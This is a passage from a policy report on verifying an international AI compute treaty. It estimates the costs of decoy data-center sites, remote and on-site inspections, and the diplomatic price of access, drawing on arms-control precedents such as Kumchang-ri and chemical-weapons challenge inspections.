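Recent sales suggest that the owner could recover the construction cost. CBRE reports that a Blue Owl fund bought a 72 MW data center for $860 million, or $1.19 billion per 100 MW. Another deal valued 288 MW at $7.8 billion, or $2.7 billion per 100 MW, but that is the expected value once the buildings are full and earning steady rent. Both deals were in Northern Virginia, where only 0.2 percent of capacity is vacant, so an empty shell elsewhere would probably sell for less.

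The treaty could lower the price of data center space, since AI accounts for much of the demand. Twenty shells would add 2,000 MW to the market. Tenants in the main American markets took up 1,456 MW in the first half of 2026, so even at that pace they would need about eight months to fill them.

Epoch AI's annual factor of 0.13 gives a higher net cost of $312 million for two years, because it includes wear and the return investors expect. Even the lower estimate of $174 million is several times the $32 million to $66 million for a level 2 dummy with imitation equipment. A powered shell is therefore a poor choice for a deceiver that only wants to waste an inspector's visit. It makes sense if the owner expects a good resale price or may want to fill the building with servers later.

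### Cryptocurrency mines

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of specialized computers that earn bitcoin or another digital currency by repeating one kind of calculation. It has a real substation, draws power day and night, and gives off as much heat as an AI data center that uses the same amount of power. It is also much cheaper to build. Blockspace's *Can bitcoin miners use AI bottlenecks to their advantage?* quotes a mining company that spends about $500,000 per MW on a mine and $7 million to $8 million per MW on an AI data center. A 100 MW mine would cost $50 million, plus perhaps $50 million to $100 million for the machines.

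A level 3 dummy that draws the full normal load would use $59 million of electricity a year and earn nothing, while a bitcoin mine would earn income from the same electricity. According to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), the world's bitcoin miners performed about 868 million trillion calculations per second in late July. If a mine's machines need 17.5 joules per trillion calculations, a typical figure for recent models, an average load of 81 MW would provide 0.53 percent of that total and earn the same share of the roughly 164,000 new bitcoins issued each year, or about 870. That would pay the electricity bill if a bitcoin sold for more than about $68,000. At $50,000, the mine would lose around $15 million a year, about a quarter of what it would cost to run heaters in a dummy.

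The most visible difference between an AI data center and a Bitcoin mine is usually the backup power. Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI* says that AI data centers often install backup generation of 1.2 to 2 times their IT power, while a mine may have little or none because it can switch off when electricity is scarce or expensive. Backup power is not a reliable test, because a deceiver can add imitation generators cheaply and many AI sites also have limited backup power. Analysys Mason (2026) finds that such AI sites are common in countries with dependable grids.

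Cooling can also help distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data center, since many mines blow outside air through the building. But some mines, including the Texas one in SatVu's thermal image, have chillers like a data center's.

Records would distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI data center better than images would. A mine that follows electricity prices uses less power when it is expensive, which the operator of a training run would rarely want to do. The owner can also show how many bitcoins the mine has earned, and inspectors can check whether that number matches the electricity it used. An honest owner would probably provide these records to avoid a visit, but a deceiver who wanted inspectors to visit and find only a legal mine would withhold them, perhaps citing commercial secrecy.

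Mines have also become more plausible as AI sites because so many are being converted to AI. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) describes this shift, and PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific will stop mining by December 31. Mining and AI can also coexist. The Uptime Institute reports that Applied Digital kept more than 100 MW of mining while planning a 250 MW AI campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, and removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website. An inspector who knew only that the company operated a mine there would have missed the AI campus.

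### Finished halls without power or customers

In November 2025, two finished data centers stood empty in Santa Clara, California, waiting for power. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reports that each was designed for 48 MW, so together they were almost the size of the 100 MW example. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and the local utility did not expect to finish its $450 million of upgrades until 2028. GovTech describes the Digital Realty building as finished on the outside with no equipment installed, which is almost exactly a level 1 dummy.

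Digital Realty told Gittelsohn and Ma that a shell accounts for 20 to 25 percent of the final construction cost, and that its American data centers average $13.3 million per MW. At those rates, a 100 MW shell would cost $266 million to $333 million, far more than the $108 million implied by Turner & Townsend's figures. Digital Realty may be counting foundations, site works and other costs that Turner & Townsend puts in other categories. By either estimate, a deceiver could save a lot by using a shell that a developer had already built.

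In the United States, few data centers are empty for lack of customers. The available capacity that CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists for the eight main markets adds up to just 148 MW, and tenants have committed to more than 80 percent of the capacity under construction. A 100 MW hall said to be waiting for tenants would equal two thirds of the vacant capacity in those markets, so an American owner would have a much better excuse in waiting for power. Even that excuse may be less convincing than headlines about delays suggest. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, says its forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent over six months.

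China has more idle capacity, though it is hard to tell how much consists of empty buildings. AIwire (2025) cited Chinese news reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) criticizes a similar figure in a J.P. Morgan report for combining AI computing centers with every other kind of data center. It also distinguishes five meanings of "utilization", including the share of racks that contain equipment and how heavily the installed chips are used.

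A common estimate is that Chinese AI computing centers use about 30 percent of their capacity. In Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud gets this figure by multiplying two averages: chips deliver 60 percent of their rated performance and carry half of their full load. A center that matched those averages would contain AI chips and give off heat, so it would be a real AI data center rather than an empty hall. This matters to an inspector because the state would presumably have to declare such a center.

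Some Chinese halls are mostly empty. Zhang says many centers use only 20 to 30 percent of their racks. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) mentions a new hall in western China that was designed for 100,000 Chinese-made chips but has equipment in less than a fifth of its racks. It explains that officials judge local projects by investment and the number of racks, while customers care about the price and performance of the computing. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* adds that remote sites often lacked fiber, skilled workers and nearby customers. Shaanxi province built 22 large data centers even though it was not a hub in the national plan.

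*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that the small coastal town of Shatian plans to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a data and computing park on a barren island. An analyst who saw a large, isolated hall with few visitors would have to consider bad planning as well as secrecy.

These halls could replace many dummies. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data center capacity in over 1,000 Chinese facilities, and reports that vacancy is high even though AI halls fill quickly. If, for illustration, a tenth of that capacity were in completely empty buildings, it would equal 24 sites of 100 MW. Much of the real vacancy, however, is probably in unused parts of working buildings.

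The supply of underused data centers could also shrink. Beijing now requires data centers to use at least 60 percent of their capacity, according to The Strategist, and bars large new ones in cities where existing sites use less than half. A Tencent executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* says demand for computing is growing three times as fast as supply.

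An empty hall looks like a data center and sometimes has the cooling units, generators and substation of one. It lacks heat, electricity consumption, chip deliveries and regular staff. Inspectors with thermal images could therefore put it near the bottom of their list, unless the deceiver added heaters. Without them, inspectors would have much more trouble telling the hall from a hidden site.

### Ordinary cloud data centers

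A working cloud data center has nearly every signal of an AI data center, including cooling units, generators, a substation, heat, fiber, staff and frequent deliveries of servers. It differs mainly in which chips the servers contain. Customers cover its costs, so its net cost as a dummy is close to zero or negative.

A building's size can suggest whether it houses AI servers. CBRE says that racks of ordinary servers have typically needed 3 to 10 kilowatts each, while racks of AI servers can need 100. A cloud data center therefore needs at least ten times as many racks for the same power. The two Santa Clara buildings, which are meant for cloud customers, have about 9,000 and 11,500 square feet of floor space per MW, so a 100 MW site like them would need roughly 900,000 to 1.15 million square feet. If an analyst found 100 MW of cooling equipment beside a building a quarter of that size, AI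 would be a likely explanation.

A large building can still house AI. CBRE notes that operators of older data centers are concentrating the available power in a few racks of AI servers and leaving other floor space underused. From outside, such a building would still have the proportions of a cloud data center.

Counting fans would not settle whether a building holds AI chips, because Amazon's standard halls can hold them but have no obvious fans outside. The standard design helps analysts identify the owner, though. Epoch AI recognized a group of buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, as Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Knowing the owner narrows the possible uses, but Amazon runs both ordinary cloud services and AI.

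Electricity bills can also be misleading. Some American contracts now require tenants to pay for 60 to 85 percent of the power they have reserved, even if they use less, according to CBRE. Inspectors would need meter readings rather than invoices. Even accurate readings would show only how much power the servers used, so an analyst would still need chip sales records, customer contracts or a look inside.

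Cloud data centers are so common that inspectors would have little reason to suspect any particular one. To use one as a dummy, a deceiver would have to make it stand out, for example by forging an order for AI chips or closing the site to its usual contractors. Such steps would cost little, though the owner might lose customers.

### Filling a building after inspectors have cleared it

When inspectors find a powered shell empty, they may remove it from their list. If they can't return, the shell becomes a safer place for AI chips than the hidden site. The deceiver could move its chips there before the inspectors reached the hidden site, and the few dozen truckloads needed for the move would be easy to miss.

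A level 2 dummy is much less useful for this purpose, because the deceiver would first have to replace its imitation equipment with real equipment. An idle commercial hall is somewhere in between. CBRE reports that preparing an existing building for a new tenant used to take weeks and now takes several months, and that converting one from air to liquid cooling can take more than six months.

A deceiver could fill an empty shell with chips after inspectors have cleared it. Inspectors could deal with this by going back, as American inspectors did at Kumchang-ri in 2000. Suppose filling the shell takes three months and training a model takes four. Chips would be in the building for seven months, so a visit every six months would be certain to find them. A single visit at a random time during a year that included those seven months would have a 58 percent chance of finding them.

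Return visits use up the quota, however. In the earlier example of 21 sites and seven visits a year, inspectors who never returned to a site would be certain to visit the hidden one within three years. If they chose at random from all 21 each year, they would have only a 70 percent chance. They would do better to save return visits for shells that someone could fill quickly, and to watch the rest by other means. Cameras at the loading doors or a seal on the main power connection could show whether anyone had started using a cleared building, if the agreement let inspectors install and check them.

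### Listing commercial sites in advance

Much of this ambiguity would disappear if states had to list their large data centers and bitcoin mines in advance and accept routine checks. A mine could provide its bitcoin receipts, a cloud company could show its servers, and the owner of an empty hall could let inspectors seal it. These visits would not need to count against a quota of challenge inspections.

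Private researchers have compiled a large part of such a list. Everlyn and colleagues track over 5,000 facilities outside China as well as the 1,000 inside it, and identify the tenants of individual buildings. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46 percent, though Epoch AI gives a range of 30 to 79 percent.

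Outsiders could use these databases to catch many omissions from a government's list of data centers, but they would struggle to prove that the list was complete. Everlyn and colleagues point out that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Still, the number of large sites is manageable. If China has about 24 GW of capacity, it can't have more than 240 data centers of 100 MW or more, and it probably has far fewer because the average facility is about 24 MW. A state could still list a hidden site as an ordinary cloud data center, so inspectors would have to check the servers on routine visits.

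Listing would also take away the deceiver's best excuse, that an empty hall is just waiting for tenants. If the agreement covered every data center above 10 MW, an unlisted hall would be a violation even if it were empty. The deceiver could still build an unlisted dummy, but inspecting it would expose the state's violation.

For this to work, the duty to list a site would have to depend on its power capacity, not on whether it contained AI chips. A rule that covered only AI data centers would leave out the mines, empty halls and ordinary cloud data centers that cause the confusion.

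## What an inspection costs in money and time

Inspectors would try to rule out a suspicious building from a distance before demanding a visit, because remote checks are cheap. A visit adds the cost of salaries, flights and equipment. No past treaty covered data centers, but inspections under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties give a fair idea of those costs.

### Checks from a distance

Public prices for satellite images are patchy, so every figure in this table is an assumption, not a quote.

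| Check on one site | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| New daylight image, sharp enough to count fans | $500–5,000 |
| Thermal satellite image | $1,000–10,000 |
| Analysts' time, 40 to 200 hours at $100 an hour | $4,000–20,000 |
| Query to chip sellers, 10 to 100 hours of staff time | $1,000–10,000 |
| Total | about $7,000–45,000 |

At these prices, taking one daylight and one thermal image a month of each of the 21 sites in the earlier example would cost $0.4 million to $3.8 million a year.

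A government with its own satellites would pay very little for each extra picture. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) used unofficial sources to put the price of one advanced American imaging satellite at $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion. That is roughly $3 billion to $4 billion today, since American consumer prices are about two and a half times as high as they were then. But the office thought that the United States was already collecting most of the images needed to check treaties as part of its other intelligence work, and that it was unlikely to buy many more satellites just for treaties.

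Querying chip sellers costs little but takes some time. American officials visited Megaspeed about a month after asking Nvidia for its sales records. They could expect an answer because Nvidia is an American company. International inspectors would need the agreement to require sellers to reply.

### The 2014 search in Jordan

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, would let up to 40 inspectors search 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a nuclear explosion (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*, 2016). The CTBTO, the organization preparing for the treaty, rehearsed such a search beside the Dead Sea in November and December 2014. The inspectors had to establish whether the fictional state of Maridia had tested a nuclear bomb.

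Accounts of the exercise's cost differ by a factor of two. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014), written during the exercise, estimates $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments donated. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015), written afterward, reports that the CTBTO's secretariat spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million in money and in kind. *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (CTBTO, 2014) also mentions $10 million of contributions in kind. The full cost was therefore probably closer to $20 million, and the lower estimate may have left out most of either the secretariat's spending or the contributions. In 2026 dollars, the two figures are about $14 million and $28 million.

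A real search might cost less than the rehearsal, because the CTBTO had to pay to stage evidence for the rehearsal, including three chemical explosions, and to have people supervise and evaluate it. But a real search might also cost more, because the treaty allows an inspection to last up to 130 days and the rehearsal lasted five weeks.

A visit to a data center should be far cheaper because the inspectors would start with an address. The inspectors in Jordan flew over the whole area, marked out 29 places of interest and made 137 field trips in the initial phase alone, and eventually found their best evidence in an old quarry. According to Mackby, they brought 431 pieces of equipment weighing 150 metric tons, including portable laboratories, because they were looking for traces of radioactive gases in the soil, one of which loses half its radioactivity every 5.24 days. Inspectors at a data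 center would only have to check whether the halls contained racks, which would take hours.

The test-ban treaty would be a poor model for speed, however. Its members have up to four days to decide on an inspection, and the inspectors then have six days to arrive. In those ten days, the owner of a hidden site could remove all the racks of a 100 MW data center with five to nine truckloads a day.

### Visits under other treaties

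The Congressional Budget Office's study also estimated the cost of a "suspect-site inspection", an older name for a challenge inspection. It assumed that the United States would send ten people to a Soviet or allied base for four to seven days, including travel and briefings, and doubled the paid days to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. Staff would cost $20,000 to $35,000 and transport $20,000 to $80,000, for a total of about $100,000 to $290,000 in 2026 dollars. The United States had not yet carried out such an inspection under the treaties in the study, but the office based its daily rates on real inspections of missile sites.

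The OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, has budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026 and approved 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW 2025). That is an average of €158,000 per inspection, or about $180,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. This probably overstates the cost of visiting a chemical plant, because the budget also pays for other verification work. For 2027, the OPCW has approved 31 more inspections and raised the verification budget by just under €1 million. If the extra inspections account for the whole increase, each adds about €31,000, or $36,000. Other spending may also have changed, but an organization with trained inspectors appears able to add a routine visit for much less than the average cost.

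Investigations of suspected violations are harder to budget for. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) describes separate funds, filled by voluntary contributions, for missions that investigate suspected chemical weapons use. The United States gave about $10 million in fiscal year 2019 through the account that generally supports this work in Syria.

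The price of an average nuclear inspection appears to be unpublished, but it can be roughly estimated from staff time. A full check of the material at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000. If training, pensions and offices double that, and an inspector works 220 days a year, one day costs about $1,000. The Congressional Budget Office's rates, adjusted for inflation, are $625 to $1,250 a day, so $1,000 seems reasonable. Ten inspectors would then cost $70,000 to $140,000, before travel.

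| Inspection | Cost in 2026 dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test-ban exercise in Jordan | $14–28 million | The whole exercise |
| Suspect-site visit, 1990 estimate | $100,000–290,000 | Inspectors and transport |
| Chemical industry inspection, 2026 | about $180,000 | Average share of the verification budget |
| Full check of a large nuclear plant | $70,000–140,000 | Inspectors' time on site |

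Most inspections of a known building therefore cost about $100,000 to $300,000. Baker also estimates from rough calculations that the direct costs of a possible system for AI chips would be lower than those of nuclear inspections or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as high.

### What would make a visit slower and more expensive

**Imitation servers.** Inspectors would not have to open every rack to find out whether a hall was full of replicas like those in the Super Micro case. Baker gives a formula for the size of a random sample, which in its simplest form is:

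Racks to open = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *s*)

If a tenth of the racks contained real AI chips, inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of those racks after opening 22. At half an hour per rack, this would take one group 11 hours. If only 1 percent contained real chips, the inspectors would have to open 230 racks for the same chance, which would take 115 hours. The sample is about the same size whether the site has 675 racks or 3,100, so adding imitation racks would barely slow the inspectors down. They could reasonably stop after 22 racks, because 1 percent of a 100 MW site is only 1 MW of chips.

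A technician can usually recognize an empty case by looking inside. If the case contains electronics, the inspectors might have to switch the machine on or compare its parts with a known chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a stricter level of auditing that includes destroying samples of hardware to examine them, but cites researchers who consider that level not yet feasible. Destroying samples would also be expensive, since servers and networking for a 100 MW site cost about $26,000 per chip. Inspectors would need this level of auditing to check for tampering, not to find out whether a hall contains chips.

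While inspectors are in one building on a large campus, workers could move chips to another. Baker suggests posting inspectors at the exits of rooms and of the whole site to check what leaves. The inspection team therefore has to grow with the number of exits, even if most of the buildings are empty.

**Underground rooms.** Baker's method for finding secret rooms is to compare a building with its declared design and watch for undeclared construction. An undeclared building has no declared design, so inspectors would have to survey it themselves. In Jordan, one team looked for a tunnel by measuring small changes in gravity on a grid of four-square-meter plots. A hectare has 2,500 such plots, so at an assumed five minutes each, one crew would need about 208 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. Ground-penetrating radar may be faster. Following the power cables and cooling pipes would usually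 be easier still, because a large underground hall needs both.

**Trade secrets.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters of chips and designing the visits to protect commercial secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated equipment. Such equipment can be expensive. At a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, the United States installed an X-ray machine that could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. The machine cost about $40 million, including research, or about $100 million in today's dollars.

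The owner of an empty hall can falsely claim that it contains trade secrets. The test-ban treaty lets the host close an area of four square kilometers to inspectors, large enough to hide an entire data center. In Jordan, the people playing the host said that permission to bring in drilling machines would normally take three weeks, and they delayed the machines for a few days. A deceiver could use the same tactics to keep inspectors waiting outside a dummy, though this might make them more suspicious.

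### An estimate for one visit to a 100 MW site

The low case is a single empty hall. Six inspectors take scheduled flights and spend four days away, including one or two at the site. The high case is a campus with imitation servers and possible underground rooms, where 20 inspectors spend 14 days. Both cases double the paid days, as the Congressional Budget Office did.

An inspector costs $1,000 a day in the low case. In the high case the average is $1,500, because a quarter of the team are chip specialists at $3,000 a day. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that senior machine learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, so even $3,000 a day might not attract the best candidates.

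| Cost to the inspecting side | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Remote checks beforehand | $7,000 | $45,000 |
| Inspectors' time | $48,000 | $840,000 |
| Travel | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Equipment and freight | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | about $95,000 | about $1.6 million |

The high-case travel figure is the Congressional Budget Office's upper estimate for a military transport aircraft, adjusted for inflation. The low-case travel figure and both equipment figures are assumptions. Flying commercially saves money but can give the host more warning. The Soviet Union sent many of its inspectors to the United States on Aeroflot, its state airline, giving up some surprise to reduce costs.

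The low case is close to the estimates for visits under other treaties. The high case is several times more expensive than those visits, but costs about a ninth of the lower figure for Jordan.

The host would also spend $48,000 in the low case and $560,000 in the high case if it provided one escort for each inspector at $1,000 a day, with the same allowance for preparation. At a dummy, the deceiver pays this bill, so it counts toward the net cost of the dummy rather than the cost of the inspection. An AI agreement could also require the host to repay the cost of inspections, as the chemical weapons treaty does for inspecting and monitoring weapons storage, destruction and production sites. If that rule covered undeclared data centers, a deceiver would have to pay for visits to its own dummies.

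Unlike a dummy, a real data center can lose useful work during an inspection. At the annual costs worked out earlier, a fully equipped 100 MW site costs $780 million a year, or $2.1 million a day. If inspectors switched off only the 22 racks in the sample for a day, the owner would lose about $70,000. Closing the whole site for 14 days would cost about $30 million, far more than the inspection. Baker and colleagues list temporarily pausing a computing cluster as a possible response to ambiguous evidence, and it would be one of the most expensive.

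The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a visit under the treaties it studied could cost a factory $0.1 million to $5 million in lost work, or $0.25 million to $12.5 million in today's dollars. For the proposed START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, it put the American cost of inspecting suspect sites in the Soviet Union at $1 million to $2 million a year, and the cost of such inspections in the United States at $1 million to $100 million. A government that demands visits under a reciprocal agreement therefore has to consider what visits to its own companies would cost.

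### Keeping inspectors ready

The estimate for a single visit leaves out most of what it takes to maintain a team of inspectors. The permanent American team at Votkinsk shows how large these standing costs can be. From 1988, about 30 Americans lived beside the factory and checked what left it, to make sure the Soviet Union was no longer producing a banned missile. The arrangement lasted 13 years.

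The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the site cost $45 million to $50 million to set up ($112 million to $125 million in 2026 dollars) and $10 million to $20 million a year to run ($25 million to $50 million in 2026 dollars). A new team arrived about every three weeks, and each rotation cost $600,000 to $700,000 for staff alone. The United States had to pay these costs regardless of how many missiles left the factory, so checking one more truck cost almost nothing.

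Hosting Soviet inspectors at a factory in Utah was more expensive. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million, or $250 million in today's dollars, to protect nearby communications from eavesdropping.

Keeping a permanent team at every suspicious building would be too expensive. At Votkinsk's running costs, 21 teams would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheaper version to work at data centers, which already have fences and cameras that both sides could monitor together. The cheaper version would suit a few powered shells.

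A small permanent staff would be enough for challenge inspections. Thirty inspectors paid twice as much as today's nuclear and chemical inspectors would cost about $5 million to $8 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office's allowance for managing and overseeing a treaty adds $12 million to $62 million in today's dollars, for a total of roughly $17 million to $70 million a year. With seven visits a year, this standing cost would be $2.5 million to $10 million per visit, well above the cost of even the most difficult visit. With 100 visits a year, it would fall to $0.2 million to $0.7 million per visit.

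A dummy doesn't cause these standing costs, because the inspectors would have to be ready even if nobody built one. If the inspectors are already on salary, one more visit adds only the cost of travel, equipment and remote checks, which is about $47,000 in the low case and $745,000 in the high case. The full standing cost would be part of the cost of inspecting a dummy only if the inspectorate had to hire more people because of the dummy.

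An inspectorate could reduce its standing costs by training people and calling them up only when needed. The test-ban treaty provides for such a roster because its members expect inspections to be rare. But inspectors with other jobs may not be able to leave within hours. A new organization would also need time to train them and agree on procedures. The CTBTO spent four years preparing for the exercise in Jordan, and the IAEA completed its model inspection agreement 13 years after it was founded.

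Dummies would use up the inspectors' time faster than their money. Thirty inspectors have about 6,600 working days a year between them. A visit in the low case takes 48 of those days, so they could make at most 137 such visits a year. A visit in the high case takes 560 days, so they could make at most 11. Twenty empty halls would occupy the inspectors for less than two months, while 20 dummies with imitation servers and suspected underground rooms would occupy them for about 20 months.

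Hiring more inspectors would solve this problem for a few million dollars a year, but member states might be slow to pay. The OPCW's budget for 2026 is only €83 million, and 32 of its members are behind on their contributions.

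## What an inspection costs in diplomacy

Getting permission for an inspection can take far more time and money than the inspection itself. In 1999 the United States negotiated for months to see a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, sent the country large amounts of food the same year, and found the tunnels empty. Agreeing to challenge inspections in advance should avoid this bargaining, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand them since 1997 and appear never to have used it.

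### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. A secret nuclear site would have broken the deal, and American intelligence suspected that Kumchang-ri was one, though the evidence didn't show what was inside. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the American nonprofit NTI, satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines under construction there in 1989. The military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was also working at the site. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space large enough for a reactor, and some analysts thought the dams and pipeline could supply it with cooling water.

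The suspicion became a political problem in August 1998, when the press reported the intelligence findings. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that members of Congress threatened to stop paying for North Korea's fuel oil. Congress eventually approved $35 million, but the president could spend it only after certifying that North Korea had no nuclear activities outside the 1994 agreement. The Clinton administration therefore needed to see the tunnels to save its policy, which gave North Korea a strong bargaining position.

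North Korea at first said it used the site to store food, and asked for $300 million, and reportedly a million tons of food, to let the Americans in. On March 16, 1999, after four rounds of talks, the two governments announced that an American team could visit in May and return later. In exchange, the United States agreed to a step to improve relations, in which American charities would run a pilot project to help North Korea grow more potatoes.

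Fourteen Americans spent May 20 to 22 at the site. *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Rubin, 1999) gives the State Department's account of the visit. The team measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex and crossed it several times, choosing its own route and pace. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock. The team saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment there or was hiding part of the complex.

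The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that the visit did not satisfy skeptics, who argued that satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site beforehand, so North Korea might have removed equipment. Rubin replied that construction had not reached the stage at which equipment would arrive. The bare rock makes his answer convincing, but the same answer would not work for a finished but empty data hall.

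American negotiators had insisted on a right to return because they expected the first visit might find nothing, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999). A second visit in May 2000 confirmed the result. Critics still pointed out that North Korea could convert the tunnels later. NTI mentions a defector's claim that the tunnels ventilated a uranium plant about 30 km away, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a Korean translation of a Chinese report on the defector's questioning.

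Kumchang-ri shows that a state can bargain hard over access to an empty site, because what it can demand depends on how badly the other side needs to inspect it. It is not a proven case of a dummy, since no public evidence shows that North Korea dug the tunnels to attract inspectors. They might have been an unfinished military facility, or a nuclear site that North Korea abandoned after the discovery.

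### How much the access cost

*U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, includes both the official denial that the United States paid for access and an account that contradicts that denial. Other sources report different figures for the amount of food.

| Source | What North Korea received | Connection to the visits |
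|---|---|---|
| US government | A potato project | A step to improve relations, with no compensation for access |
| GAO | 100,000 tons of food as part of that project | US officials said that North Korea saw the project partly as something it received for access |
| Disarmament Diplomacy | 400,000 tons, announced the day before the team set out | The United States had signaled more food aid as part of the March agreement |
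| Congressional Research Service, cited by GAO | At least 500,000 tons of new food aid | In return for multiple inspections |
| NTI | 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million | North Korea accepted food instead of cash |

Most of these amounts are probably parts of the same total. The United States announced 100,000 tons on March 22, promised another 100,000 for the potato project in April, and added 400,000 in May. These add up to 600,000 tons, which matches the Arms Control Association's total for the year. The press also reported a confidential document promising 500,000 tons in exchange for the inspections.

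American officials maintained that they gave the food for humanitarian reasons. North Korea was in a famine that had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and by some estimates as many as 2.5 million. The United States had also given 500,000 tons in 1998, before it had any agreement on access. The access agreement accounts for only the extra 100,000 tons if the United States would have given the same amount again in 1999, and for all 600,000 if it would have given nothing.

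NTI's valuation is $500 a ton, which seems high. GAO says the United States had contributed nearly $400 million of food since 1995. Even if all of that went to the 1.1 million tons promised in 1998 and 1999, the average would be only about $360 a ton, though this may leave out shipping. At that price, the extra 100,000 tons would be worth $36 million, while NTI values the full amount at $300 million. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so the range is about $72 million to $600 million today, or $36 million to $300 million for each of the two visits. That is at least 20 times the $1.6 million estimated earlier for a difficult inspection of a data center.

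The food was useful in its own right, so this was not a pure loss. The charities estimated that the 100,000 tons in the joint project reached nearly 2.7 million people. The potatoes were less successful. Late planting and bad weather helped limit the first harvest to about 3,000 tons, when 8,400 to 12,600 had been possible.

### A right that nobody has used

Any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 members can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Under the convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over individual rooms, but it cannot legally refuse the visit. At Kumchang-ri, by contrast, nine months passed between the press reports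 and the first visit.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years. During that time, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) stated that there had still been no request. None appears to have followed as of December 2026.

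The accusations have continued. In October 2023, seven members formally asked Russia to explain its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Russia denied the allegation, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank that favors more pressure on Russia. On March 5, 2026, five European members sent Russia another formal request for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), and Russia replied eight days later. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), delivered that month, Germany accused Russia of twice poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with chemical weapons. None of these governments then demanded an inspection.

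Some governments have bombed suspected chemical weapons sites for which no treaty member had requested such an inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France attacked three sites in Syria after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026) describes Israel's June 2025 bombing of a research complex in Iran where Israel said Iran was developing chemical weapons. Israel could not have requested an inspection because it has not ratified the treaty, but the United States and other members that shared its suspicions could have.

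Tucker, summarizing a workshop of 28 experts, gives three reasons for states' reluctance to request inspections: political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. The experts also thought that years of disuse had led people to expect the first inspection to expose a clear violation. It probably would not, because a guilty state would rather refuse entry than let inspectors find filled chemical weapons.

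Procedure may add to the reluctance. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must try every form of consultation before requesting an inspection, while the European Union reads the treaty as encouraging consultation without requiring it. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can also stop an inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Greengarden thinks the Council would have been unlikely to do so in the Syrian case, since at least 12 members had supported the airstrikes and 11 votes would have been enough to prevent a block.

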